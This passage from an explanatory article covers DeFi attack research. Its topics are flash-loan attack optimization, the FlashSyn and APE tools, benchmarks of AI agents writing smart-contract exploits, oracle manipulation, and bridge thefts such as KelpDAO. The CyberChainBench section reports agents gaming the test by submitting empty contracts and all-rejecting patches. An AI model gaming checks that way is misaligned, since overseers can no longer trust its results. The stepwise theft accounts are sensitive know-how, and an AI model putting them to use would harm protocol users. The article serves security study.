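The objective is the attacker's profit once the debt to Compound has been repaid at the later market price of 39.08 ETH per WBTC:

profit = R − p₂ − 39.08 × w.

The constraints come from the contracts:

- Neither deposit can be negative, and together they cannot exceed the 10,000 ETH loan.
- Compound had only 155.70 WBTC to lend, so w cannot be larger than that.
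- bZx had only 4,858.74 ETH to lend, which limits s − p₂.
- The attacker must be able to repay the flash loan, so R must be at least p₁ + p₂.

The formula gives a profit of about 1,172 ETH for the attacker's real choices of 5,500 and 1,300, close to the actual profit. A standard optimizer from a free software library found that 2,470.08 and 1,456.23 would have given 2,778.94 ETH, or 2.37 times as much. The optimizer took 6.1 milliseconds on average.

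In the solution, p₂ is as large as bZx's funds allowed, because a bigger push raises the price at which the attacker can sell. p₁ is set so that the pool's quote falls back to 39.08 after the attacker has sold. Any WBTC sold beyond that point loses money, since the attacker must buy it back at 39.08. The real attacker sold far too much, and sold the last of it for less than a third of what it cost to replace.

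Qin and colleagues then tried the attack on a private copy of the blockchain from just before the theft. The real contracts rejected some amounts that the formula allowed, and 1,344 was the largest p₂ that worked. With adjusted amounts, the flash loan transaction alone earned 1,958.01 ETH instead of 71.41.

They did the same for a second attack on bZx three days later, which manipulated a price oracle. The optimizer had three amounts to choose and took 12.9 milliseconds. Better amounts would have raised the profit from $634,900 to $1.1 million, 1.73 times as much. The best solution without a gas limit would have made 6,323.93 ETH, compared with the attacker's 2,381.41 ETH, but it needed more gas than a block could hold in February 2020. With the gas limited, the profit fell to 4,167.01 ETH.

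Cao and colleagues object that the 39.08 in the first calculation is a price from the days after the attack, which the attacker couldn't have known. They solved the problem again using only information available at the time, valuing the position in Compound at the rate at which the attacker had borrowed. On that basis, the attacker made 1,446 ETH and could have made 2,914. The objection is fair, but it changes little, because the attacker missed about half the possible profit on either calculation. They also found that the real attack was close to failing. The attacker deposited 5,500 of the 6,800 ETH committed in Compound, and a deposit larger than about 5,523 ETH would not have left enough to repay the loan.

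### Searching for the sequence of calls

Qin and colleagues started from attacks that had already happened, so they knew which contracts to call and in what order, and they worked out the formulas by hand. Someone looking for a new attack has neither the sequence of calls nor the formulas. If a protocol has 15 useful calls, there are 50,625 possible sequences of four calls and about 2.6 billion sequences of eight, and each sequence has its own amounts to optimize.

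The formulas also make the search harder. Uniswap's rule fits on one line, but Curve, an exchange for stablecoins, uses an equation with no closed-form solution, so its contract finds the answer by repeated approximation. In *FlashSyn*, Chen, Beillahi and Long (2024) gave one of Curve's functions to a program that tries to derive exact formulas from code. The program ran out of memory, even after they had simplified the function. Other contracts have no published source code.

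FlashSyn, their tool, does without the exact formulas. It works as follows:

1. It runs each candidate call up to a few thousand times on a private copy of the blockchain, with different amounts and starting conditions, and records the results.
2. It fits a simple function to the records, either a polynomial or an interpolation between nearby points.
3. It lists the possible sequences up to a set length and discards unpromising ones, such as those that spend a token before acquiring it.
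4. For each remaining sequence, it uses the fitted functions to find the amounts with the highest predicted profit.
5. It runs the best candidates on the private copy. If the real profit differs too much from the prediction, it adds the new results to its records and fits the functions again.

The third step removes about nine sequences in ten. The fifth corrects the fit in the places the optimizer has searched, which is important because an optimizer using an approximate formula tends to choose points where the formula overestimates the profit.

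Chen and colleagues tested FlashSyn on 16 protocols that had lost money to flash loan attacks and on two practice puzzles. The polynomial version found a profitable attack for 16 of the 18, in 27 minutes on average, and its profits averaged 94.5% of those in the original attacks. On the first bZx attack, it found a profit of 2,392 ETH in seven minutes. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with exact formulas written by hand, allowing themselves more than four hours to write them for each protocol. That version solved only seven, mostly because the other contracts were closed-source or too complicated to summarize. FlashSyn failed on two protocols because the attacks needed more precise amounts than its fitted functions could supply.

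For ten of the protocols, the tool also found profitable sequences that the original attackers had not used. Some exploited the same flaw in a different way, while others were arbitrage. FlashSyn can't distinguish the two, because its objective measures only the increase in the attacker's balance. A human auditor has to decide which results the client would want to fix.

The score of 16 out of 18 makes FlashSyn seem better at discovering attacks than these results show. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave FlashSyn the same set of calls that the real attackers had used, so it had to find only the order and the amounts. In a second experiment, they supplied only the contract addresses, and a companion program picked out the candidate calls. This worked for 11 of 14 protocols, but the addresses also came from the real attacks, and the protocols had known flaws. Better evidence comes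 from a three-month collaboration with the auditing company Quantstamp, in which FlashSyn found two previously unknown flaws in protocols under audit.

The tool has other limits. The number of call sequences grows exponentially with their length, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking a large protocol one module at a time. A person must mark which stored values each call reads and changes. The search also assumes a flash loan is available and excludes attacks that depend on reentrancy.

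Discovering an attack is therefore harder than tuning one. Once the sequence of calls is fixed, the profit is usually a smooth function of a few numbers, and an optimizer can test small changes to find which way to move. A search for the sequence itself has no such guidance. Three of the four calls in an attack may earn nothing or lose money without the fourth, so nothing shows that the search is close until it has all four. Deciding which contracts and calls to consider is harder still, and FlashSyn leaves much of that to people. Newer systems such as *EvoPoC* (2026) use a language model to propose the sequence.

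### Bots that copy pending transactions

Another way to get a working sequence is to copy someone else's. A transaction normally waits in public view for a few seconds before it enters a block. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) described bots that watched these pending transactions, simulated them, and bid against each other in fees for an earlier place in the block. A generalized front-runner is a bot that copies any profitable transaction, whatever its purpose. It first runs the transaction privately with its own address in place of the sender's. If its balance goes up, it submits the copy with a higher fee.

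*Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) found that building such bots took no advanced programming and that example code was easy to find. The "dark forest" comes from two would-be rescuers who compared the pool of pending transactions to a forest full of predators. They had found tokens that anyone could withdraw by calling a certain function, and they expected bots to copy their call as soon as they sent it. A rescuer could avoid this by sending the transaction privately to a mining pool, one of the groups that assembled Ethereum's blocks before validators took over in 2022, but then had to trust the pool not to take the money.

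Attackers and traders responded by sending their transactions through contracts that accept calls only from their owner, so a simple copy fails. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called APE that gets around this protection. APE runs the copy and compares it with the original to find where they diverge, for example at a check on the caller's address. It then makes its own version of the protected contract, with the check removed and the payout redirected to itself, and tests whether the result makes a profit. The whole process took 0.07 seconds on average, at a time when Ethereum produced a block about every 13 seconds.

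The researchers applied APE to every transaction in the year to July 2022. It could have earned $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain that runs EVM contracts. About half of the Ethereum total came from copying 13 known attacks on DeFi protocols, and APE could have copied 22 more on BNB Smart Chain. These sums are upper limits, because the calculation assumes a miner who sees every pending transaction and can always go first. They still show why Kou and Shen count competition among an attacker's costs, because a thief who sends an attack publicly may lose all the profit to a bot that copies it, even if the bot's owner knows nothing about the victim.

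The same technique could protect users if a validator copied an attack, took the money first and returned it, as the volunteers did with The DAO's remaining ether. But the validator might keep the money, and the researchers leave open how to reward validators who return it.

APE needs a working transaction to copy, so it can't invent an attack, and it can't follow a strategy spread over several transactions. A trader can sometimes avoid being copied by splitting a plan into transactions that make no profit individually. An attacker using a flash loan can't do this, because the loan, the attack and the repayment must all be in one transaction. If the attacker sends that transaction publicly, the bots can see the whole attack before it runs, so the attacker's best protection is to send it privately to whoever is assembling the next block.

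## AI agents that find and write exploits

FlashSyn relied on people to choose the contracts and annotate the calls. A language model can do both itself by reading the source code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line. The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. In July 2025, Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou described A1, an agent that generates smart contract exploits. Several groups have since built standard tests for such agents, with scores ranging from complete success to no success.

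### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI developer Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a test containing 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the test software makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a past block. The agent receives the contract's source code and balances, and must find a flaw and write a script that profits from it. It has 60 minutes, and it can compile code, send transactions to the copy and look up the best route for swapping one token for another. It starts with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, so it doesn't need a flash loan.

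At the end, the software runs the script and checks whether the agent's balance has grown by at least 0.1 ETH, or 0.1 BNB on BNB Smart Chain. Xiao and colleagues chose this threshold so an agent couldn't pass with a tiny arbitrage. Like FlashSyn's objective, this check measures profit, not whether the designers would have objected.

Xiao and colleagues gave ten models eight tries at each of 405 contracts. Together, the models solved 207 and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Many of these thefts are described online, so the models may have read about them in training (contamination). The researchers also counted separately the contracts that were exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of these 34, taking $4.6 million in simulated money. Opus 4.5, the best of the three, solved 13 of the 20 contracts that were new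 to it.

Xiao and colleagues estimate that the amount models took in simulation doubled every 1.3 months over the year. This estimate is sensitive to two contracts that accounted for 92% of the money, since a model's total depends heavily on whether it solved them. Measuring money still reveals differences that counting solved contracts would not. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited a token called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by also draining other pools with the same weakness.

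### A scan of live contracts

All 405 contracts were known to be vulnerable, but a real attacker would also have to pay for many fruitless searches. To estimate that cost, Xiao and colleagues turned to contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain between April and October 2025 and kept only the 2,849 that were actively traded tokens with published source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

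Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. One was in a token that paid its holders a share of every trade. Its developers had forgotten to mark the function for estimating these rewards as read-only, so each call credited the caller with extra tokens. The other was in a service for launching tokens. If a token's creator had not named anyone to receive the trading fees, any caller could name themselves.

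The GPT-5 scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218 before gas. Timing affected the profit more than the cost of the model did. The reward flaw was worth about $2,500 on the day of the scan but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against the token. The researchers could not reach the token's developers, and while they were arranging a rescue, an anonymous white-hat recovered the money and returned it to its owners.

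### EVMbench and 22 recent thefts

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench, a benchmark, in February 2026. It draws on 120 flaws from 40 public audit contests and has separate tasks for detecting, patching and exploiting them. The best agents detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. The designers concluded that the main difficulty was finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

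OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that sells audits and was preparing AI tools, objected that most of the contest reports were public before the models' training data ended. It also reviewed some of the newer flaws and judged that four labelled high-severity were invalid. One was an alleged reentrancy bug in a function that lets depositors redeem their shares of a pool. The toy bank set the attacker's balance to zero, but this contract subtracts the shares withdrawn. If an attacker with 10 shares nests four withdrawals of 10, the contract has to subtract a total of 40 from 10. Since version 0.8, Solidity has reverted any transaction in which a subtraction would go below zero, so the attack fails.

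*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test with more agents. The best exploitation score on the original tasks was 61.1%. The paper then tested five agents on 22 real thefts that took place after all the models were released. Each agent had six hours per theft, working on a copy of the blockchain from one block before the attack, and succeeded only if its transactions made a net profit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded.

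In a separate detection task on the same thefts, the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. The agents attempting exploits spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions, and others could not combine the token approvals, loans and trades that the attack required. Peng, Wu and Zhou conclude that exploiting a flaw is a serious obstacle, separate from finding it. But the sample is small, and they ran most configurations only once.

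### CyberChainBench

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, used 541 past thefts. The best agent overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex software, scored 43.7% for exploitation, 37.5% for detection and 23.4% for patching. These percentages measure different things:

- In the exploitation task, the researchers tell the agent what type of flaw the contract has and which function contains it. The score is the agent's profit as a share of the real attacker's, up to 100%, averaged over 200 cases.
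- In the detection task, the agent has to name both the type and the function correctly, with no partial credit.
- In the patching task, the new code must stop the original attack and still accept legitimate past transactions.

The exploitation task gives the agent the answer to the detection task, so the scores don't show that exploiting a flaw is easier than finding it. Some detection failures also depend on debatable labels. The most common mistake was classifying an accounting error as price manipulation, and a rounding error in a trading function could reasonably be classified as either.

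An agent can prevent an attack by patching the function to reject every call, but this also stops legitimate transactions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its patches both blocked the attack and let legitimate transactions through. Huang and colleagues began requiring patches to do both after agents in an early version of the test submitted ones that rejected every call. Another early version awarded 0.3 points for any exploit script that compiled, and agents collected the points by submitting empty contracts, a form of reward hacking.

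### Why the scores disagree

Both sets of researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the same software, Anthropic's Claude Code.

| | Peng, Wu and Zhou's 22 thefts | CyberChainBench exploitation task |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the thefts | After the models' release | 2020 to 2026, mostly before 2025 |
| Hints | None | Type of flaw and function |
| Time limit | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Success | Any net profit | Share of the real attacker's profit |
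| Access to models | Through a reseller | Safety filters off where possible |
| Score of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 22 | 37.4% |

The time limits can't explain the gap, since the agents given twelve times as long did worse. Contamination probably explains only a little of it. In CyberChainBench, the exploitation score of the newer Opus 4.7 fell from 44.9% on older thefts to 38.8% on those from 2025 onwards. OpenZeppelin puts the end of Opus 4.6's training data at May 2025 and GPT-5.2's at August, so Huang and colleagues can't be right that all the later thefts fall outside every model's training data. SCONE-bench provides stronger evidence, because Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, solved 13 of 20 contracts it could not have read about.

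Help with the task probably matters more. In EVMbench's experiments, GPT-5.2's exploitation score rose from 62.5% to 95.8% when the researchers gave it detailed hints. SCONE-bench provided ample starting money, a tool for finding trading routes and eight tries, though it did not reveal the flaw. Peng, Wu and Zhou's agents had to arrange their own funds, and this was one of the steps where they failed. A score of exactly zero is still surprising, because all or nearly all the agents in the detection task found six of the 22 flaws, some of them simple arithmetic errors. Something in the test's set-up may have held the agents back. Running one agent on the same thefts under both sets of conditions would help to show how much the conditions matter.

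### Later models

Two months after the 110 failures, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They updated SCONE-bench with 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, when the newest training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than any other model they tested. It again had eight tries per contract, and the sample was small. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests. If the sceptics are right, the perfect score may partly reflect the choice of contracts and the repeated tries, since GPT-5.5 captured less than half the available profit in CyberChainBench even when given the flaw's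 location.

By autumn, cheap models could do much of this work. *Beyond Copying* (Peng, Huang et al., 2026) tested six models on 61 past cases, each rebuilt in five versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September, exploited 65.2% of the resulting contracts within an hour, at an average cost of $0.21 per attempt. The weakest model exploited 27.9%.

The researchers used the altered versions to test for copying. They kept each flaw but changed what an attacker had to do before reaching it, for instance by requiring users to register first, so that the published attack no longer worked. Giving two of the models the published attack raised the success rate by 33.6 percentage points on the original contracts, but by only 9.8 points on versions with two such changes. Without the published attack, the same two models did no worse on the altered contracts than on the originals, so they weren't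 just repeating old attacks. They could still search the web, however, and agents sometimes copied an answer they found there and adapted it.

An agent can find a flaw and still fail to exploit it. In one case, a vault returned a depositor's token before deleting the record of the deposit, the same mistake as in the toy bank. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognized the reentrancy, but its helper contract could not authorize the deposit needed to start the attack, so all 45,000 reward tokens stayed in the vault. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max authorized the deposit and took all but eight of the tokens.

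The evidence on the most capable autumn models comes from tests on ordinary software rather than smart contracts. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of programs. These tests require some of the same skills as contract exploits, such as tracing how a program behaves at its limits, but they don't require arranging loans and trades.

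### Thieves and defenders

None of these tests shows that thieves already use AI agents. The public ledger records the calls an attacker made, and those calls look the same whether a person or a model composed them. Four days after Xiao and colleagues' agents found the flaw in the token-launching service, someone exploited it on the real blockchain and took about $1,000, but the ledger doesn't show how that person found it. Proof that a thief used AI would have to come from another source, such as a seized computer or an AI company's logs.

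The evidence of AI use in defence is more direct. *SmartMemory* (2026) describes an agent that looks for mismatches between a contract and the off-chain software that communicates with it. The agent produced 69 warnings when an auditing firm ran it on 325 live applications. Reviewers confirmed 55 of them and found that 36 involved previously unknown, exploitable flaws. The developers fixed all 36. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied files of written instructions that tell an agent how to audit. With these files available, GPT-5.5's detection score on EVMbench rose by 22.8%.

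Bug reports have increased too, but the cause is less clear. Immunefi runs programmes in which projects pay outsiders to report flaws. It reported an 18% rise in confirmed and paid reports in July, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). Its count of prevented threats fell from 339 in May to 317 in June, then rose to 374 in July, so part of the increase made up for June's drop. The article does not attribute the rise to AI.

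People in the industry disagree about whether attackers or defenders will benefit. In May 2026, OpenZeppelin's co-founder Manuel Aráoz called coding agents "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and argued that attackers have the advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders must fix them all. Peng, Wu and Zhou, two of whom have worked at the security firm BlockSec, see agents as a first filter before human auditors. The detection scores above don't support "superhuman", but CyberChainBench gives some support to Aráoz's point about the imbalance, since only 153 of its 541 exploited contracts had a built-in way to switch to new code. For the rest, developers had to find the flaw before deployment, when they could have run the same agents themselves.

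## Price oracles and bridges as manipulable inputs

In some of the largest thefts, the contract had none of the coding mistakes that auditors, whether people or AI agents, look for. It computed correctly, but the attacker could set one of its inputs. For example, a contract that lends up to the value of the collateral divided by 1.5 will make bad loans if the borrower can choose that value. Bridges, which release assets on one blockchain on evidence of a deposit on another, have the same problem because the contract holding the assets cannot read the other blockchain directly.

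### The cost of moving a price

If a lender reads its prices from an AMM, its safety depends on how much it costs to push them. In a pool holding x of the token that a trader pays in, a payment of Δx multiplies the price of the other token by (1 + Δx / x)². Writing m for this multiple and solving for the payment gives

Δx = (√m − 1) × x.

Quadrupling the price in a pool with 1,000 ETH takes 1,000 ETH. A hundredfold increase takes 9,000 ETH, nine times as much, because the payment grows with the square root of the price multiple.

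An attacker who trades into the pool and back in one transaction recovers all of this except the fees, which are about 3 ETH on the 1,000 ETH at Uniswap's rate.

Manipulation is far more expensive if the attacker has to leave the price high for a while. Arbitrageurs sell into the pool until the price is back where it started, and the attacker is left with tokens worth less than they cost. Ignoring fees, the loss is

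x × (√m + 1/√m − 2).

| Price multiplied by | ETH paid into a pool with 1,000 ETH | ETH lost if arbitrageurs restore the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 100 | 9 |
| 2 | 414 | 121 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 8,100 |

Neither formula includes the lender's size. A pool with 1,000 ETH can set the price for a lender with 100,000 ETH, in which case an attacker could steal much more than the manipulation costs.

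A lender can make the same mistake with quantities. OtterSec's *The $200m bluff* considers a lender that accepts shares in an AMM pool as collateral and values them by what the pool holds. In its example, each share is worth $300 until a trader buys SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, from the pool with 998,500 USDC. This leaves the pool with 1 million USDC and 0.015 SOL. The lender now values each share at over $100,000, even with correct prices for both tokens, because the trade changed how many of each the pool holds.

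### The bZx attack of 18 February 2020

Three days after the first theft from bZx, someone attacked it again. This time the target was its price for sUSD, a dollar stablecoin. bZx read the price from Uniswap and from a pool on another exchange, Kyber. The market rate was 268.30 sUSD per ETH. Qin and colleagues reconstructed the attack, which took a single transaction:

1. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH from bZx in a flash loan.
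2. They spent 540 ETH on sUSD at Uniswap, which pushed the rate there down to 106.05 sUSD per ETH.
3. They spent 360 ETH on sUSD at Kyber, which pushed that rate down to 108.44.
4. They bought another 943,838 sUSD from its issuer, Synthetix, for 3,517.86 ETH. Synthetix still sold at the market rate.
5. They deposited all 1,099,841 sUSD with bZx as collateral and borrowed 6,799.27 ETH.
6. They repaid the 7,500 ETH and kept 2,381.41 ETH.

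Uniswap's pool held 879.757 ETH at a rate of 276.71 sUSD per ETH. By the formula above, a payment of 540 ETH multiplies the price of sUSD by 2.60, which should lower the rate to about 106 sUSD per ETH. The actual rate fell to about that level.

bZx used the less generous of the two rates, 108.44, and required 150% collateral, so it lent 1 ETH for roughly every 162 sUSD. At the market rate it would have required 402 sUSD, and the same collateral would have supported a loan of only 2,733 ETH. bZx's lenders were left with sUSD worth 4,099 ETH in place of the 6,799 ETH they had lent, a loss of 2,700 ETH. That is 319 ETH more than the attacker gained. The 319 ETH is what the attacker overpaid in the two small pools, so it was the real cost of the manipulation.

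Taking the more cautious of two prices did not protect bZx, because one borrower could move both pools in the same transaction.

### Time-averaged prices

A lender can use a pool's average price over a period such as the last half hour. Uniswap v2 keeps a running total of prices for this purpose. The total counts only the price at the end of each block, so pushing the price up and back down within one transaction doesn't affect the average. To move the average, an attacker has to leave the price high until the next block, which rules out using a flash loan and gives arbitrageurs a chance to trade.

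Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so half an hour is 150 blocks. Suppose an attacker wants to double the half-hour average price in the pool with 1,000 ETH. If the attacker held the price at twice its normal level for all 150 blocks, they would lose 121 ETH per block to arbitrageurs, or about 18,200 ETH in all. Multiplying the price by 151 for one block would be cheaper, because it takes 11,288 ETH and loses about 10,370. The third version of Uniswap removes this cheaper option by averaging the logarithm of the price. To double that average in a single block, the attacker would have to multiply the price by 2¹⁵⁰, so holding the price at twice its normal level for the full half hour becomes the cheapest option.

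These sums apply only if arbitrageurs can trade in the next block. An attacker who controls the validators for two consecutive blocks can raise the price at the end of the first and lower it at the start of the second, losing only the fees.

An average also lags behind the current price by design. If a token's price really falls from 1 ETH to 0.5 ETH, its half-hour average is still 0.83 ETH ten minutes later. A lender that requires 150% collateral would then lend 0.56 ETH against a token worth 0.5 ETH, even without any manipulation.

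### Reporters and price networks

Another approach is to have people or companies report prices from outside the blockchain. The security researcher samczsun sorts price oracles into five kinds in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*. The simplest is a single account that the project controls, usually with one key because it has to post updates quickly. Whoever gets that key, or can change the data before the account signs it, can set the price.

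Several reporters are safer than one if the contract takes the median of their figures. With five reporters, two liars cannot move the median outside the range of the honest reports, whereas a single liar could move an average as far as they liked. This works only while most reporters are honest and their sources are independent. If all five read the same exchange, an attacker can manipulate the price there and the reporters will honestly report it. Chainlink, the best-known price network, takes the median of answers from many operators who draw on several sources. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* credits Chainlink and time-averaged prices, among other defences, with making flash loan attacks rare by 2025.

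In recent thefts, attackers have instead targeted the path that prices take from the reporter to the contract. In July 2026, an attacker took $23.75 million from the trading platform Ostium. According to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026), the attacker broke into the servers that supplied Ostium's prices, passed off false reports as valid, and quickly opened and closed large positions at those prices. Move Maverick's *Real World Exploit* describes a simpler fault in Typus Finance's price module, where a missing check let any address update the prices.

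The lender Bonzo Lend lost about $9.05 million in the same month as Ostium's loss. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* reports that the attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth a few dollars in total, then submitted a price update that overstated the token's value by a factor of about a trillion. A contract supplied by the oracle company Supra checked the signature on each update by testing whether an equation held. Rekt's *Bonzo Finance* explains that the contract did not first check that the numbers in the update were well formed, and the attacker's malformed numbers satisfied the equation without a valid signature.

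A second price source would have made this attack harder. QuillAudits notes that Bonzo had prices from both Chainlink and Supra for some tokens but not for SAUCE, and recommends comparing the two before trusting either. But a lender that requires two sources has to stop when it has only one. In May 2026, the lending market Tydro stayed closed until a second oracle was available, according to The Defiant's *Tydro Keeps Markets Paused After Chaos Labs Flags Suspected Nation State Attack*.

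### Limits on prices and loans

A contract can also reject prices that look implausible. Clawditor's *BonqDAO* (2023), an account of a theft that used a false price report, suggests capping how much a price can change, for instance at 10% per hour, and waiting before using a new report so that others can dispute it. Any such cap would have blocked Bonzo's trillionfold increase. An attacker could still double a price in eight hours under a 10% hourly cap, so the cap helps only if someone notices in that time. During a real crash, it would also cause the lender to overvalue the collateral.

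None of these checks helps much if the attacker moves the real market, as Eisenberg did with MNGO. Honest reporters will then give the inflated price, because people are paying it. A post on DEV Community describes a similar attack on the lender Venus, which had accepted THE, a token few people traded, as collateral. The attacker drove up its price and borrowed about $5.07 million, leaving about $2.15 million in debt that Venus could not recover. Venus had lost $716,000 in much the same way a year earlier.

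A borrowing cap limits the damage in such cases. If a lender will lend at most $1 million in total against a token, and holding up the token's price costs $2 million, the attack loses money even if every price check fails. The cap must apply to the token rather than to each account, since one person can open many accounts. Whoever sets the cap also has to estimate how much money it would take to move the market, and lower the cap when traders leave. Honest borrowers dislike caps, and caps reduce a lender's income, so lenders are constantly tempted to raise them.

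### Bridges as oracles

A typical bridge locks tokens in a contract on one blockchain and issues the same number of copies on another. To get the originals back, a holder destroys the copies, and the contract releases the locked tokens. The invariant is that the contract holds at least as many tokens as there are copies. Neither blockchain's contracts can read the other blockchain, so someone must report each deposit to the second and each destruction of copies to the first. A bridge is therefore an oracle for events on another blockchain.

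An attacker who forges a price still has to find a lender and post some collateral, but a false report to a bridge can release the locked tokens directly. The formula for the cost of moving a price doesn't apply to bridges because there is no pool to trade against. The attacker instead has to corrupt or deceive the parties who make the report, or get a false report past the code that checks it.

### Ronin, Wormhole and Nomad

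Immunefi puts the loss from the attack on Ronin, a blockchain run by the game company Sky Mavis, at $624 million. Ronin's bridge had nine validators and released money when five of them signed. In March 2022, an attacker stole the four keys that Sky Mavis held. Sky Mavis had also been allowed to sign for another organization, the Axie DAO, and nobody had fully cancelled that permission, so the attacker used it to get the fifth signature. Breaking into one company was therefore enough to control five validators. Sky Mavis did not notice for six days, until a user complained that a withdrawal had failed.

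In February 2022, an attacker took $326 million from Wormhole without stealing any keys. Wormhole's validators sign a statement that a deposit was made, and its contract on Solana relied on a system program to check their signatures. The contract read a record of the check but did not verify that the record was genuine. The attacker supplied a fake record, and the contract issued 120,000 tokens representing ether that nobody had deposited.

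Nomad's bridge, which lost $190 million in August 2022, was designed to accept a message only if someone had proved that it belonged to an approved batch. The contract's records returned zero by default for any unproved message. During an upgrade, the developers accidentally marked zero as an approved batch, so the contract accepted messages without any proof. Hundreds of people then copied the first thief's transaction and put in their own addresses.

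Wormhole and Nomad had coding errors that a careful auditor could have found. At Ronin, the code correctly counted five valid signatures.

### KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. Its bridge used LayerZero, a system for sending messages between blockchains, in which each application chooses the verifiers that must confirm a message. KelpDAO had chosen only one, run by LayerZero Labs. On 18 April 2026, that verifier confirmed a false message that 116,500 rsETH had been destroyed on a blockchain called Unichain. KelpDAO's contract on Ethereum then released the same amount, worth about $292 million, which reduced its balance from 116,723 rsETH to 223.

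LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how the attackers, whom investigators have linked to North Korea, fed the verifier false data. In March they tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code, which gave them access to the company's servers. The verifier checked events on Unichain by querying several servers, some internal and some run by an outside provider. The attackers altered two internal servers to return false data to the verifier and accurate data to the company's monitoring tools. They then flooded the outside provider with traffic until it stopped responding. The verifier switched to the two altered servers and signed the false message with its real keys, which the attackers never obtained.

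Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says the contract on Ethereum "did exactly what it was designed to do". The forgery was visible in the message numbers. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) notes that Ethereum accepted message number 308 from Unichain when Unichain had sent only 307. But the contract could not have compared the two numbers itself, because the count of sent messages is on Unichain.

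LayerZero Labs argues that a second, independent verifier would have stopped the theft, and says KelpDAO had switched from two required verifiers to one. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero had approved the setup, according to The Defiant. Both companies have an interest in who is blamed. Immunefi found that 47% of applications on LayerZero had the same single-verifier setup, so KelpDAO's choice was not unusual. LayerZero also admitted it was wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*.

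LayerZero no longer lets its verifier serve as the only one, and the verifier now compares answers from several independent sources before it signs. KelpDAO announced a move to Chainlink's bridge, which uses 16 independent operators, according to *KelpDAO Blames LayerZero for $292M Exploit, Plans Chainlink-Powered Relaunch* (Oramas, 2026). As with price reporters, the number of verifiers matters less than whether they are independent, because two verifiers that query the same altered servers would sign the same false message.

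Bridges can also replace verifiers with a mathematical proof of what happened on the other blockchain. Users then don't have to trust a company, but they still have to trust the cryptography. In December 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers warned that BN254, a mathematical curve that many such proof systems use, should be considered insecure. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that the researchers did not explain the weakness.

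### The bad debt on Aave

Selling 116,500 rsETH at once would have crashed its price. The attackers instead deposited 89,567 rsETH, then valued at $221 million, as collateral with the lender Aave and borrowed ether tokens worth about $193 million. Aave had never dealt with the bridge, and its contracts also worked correctly. They valued rsETH at its usual price, although the false message to the bridge had left many of the tokens unbacked.

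How much Aave stood to lose depended on which holders of rsETH would bear the loss. Two days after the theft, the bridge contract held 40,373 rsETH against 152,577 copies on other blockchains, a shortfall of 112,204. Aave's report modelled two outcomes:

- If KelpDAO spread the shortfall over all rsETH, each token would lose 15.12% of its value, and Aave would have $123.7 million in debts that the collateral did not cover.
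- If only the copies on other blockchains bore the loss, they would lose 73.54%, and the bad debt would be $230.1 million.

Aave had lent many borrowers up to 95% of the value of their rsETH, so a fall of much more than 5% in that value was enough to leave Aave with bad debt. Other depositors rushed to withdraw. Delphi Digital's *LayerZero Kelp Aave Exploit Debrief Analysis Reflections* reports that within hours Aave had lent out all the ether and stablecoins in its main markets, so the remaining depositors had to wait.

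People repaired much of the damage by overriding the code. A council that governs the Arbitrum blockchain froze 30,766 ETH in one of the attackers' accounts. Aave's governance then changed its own oracle's price for rsETH so that the attackers' loans would no longer have enough collateral and Aave could liquidate them, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). Dozens of DeFi projects contributed money to refill the bridge. By 25 May, KelpDAO said rsETH was fully backed again, according to AMBCrypto's *KelpDAO says rsETH recovery completed as backing returns above 100%*.

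### Hydration and Drift

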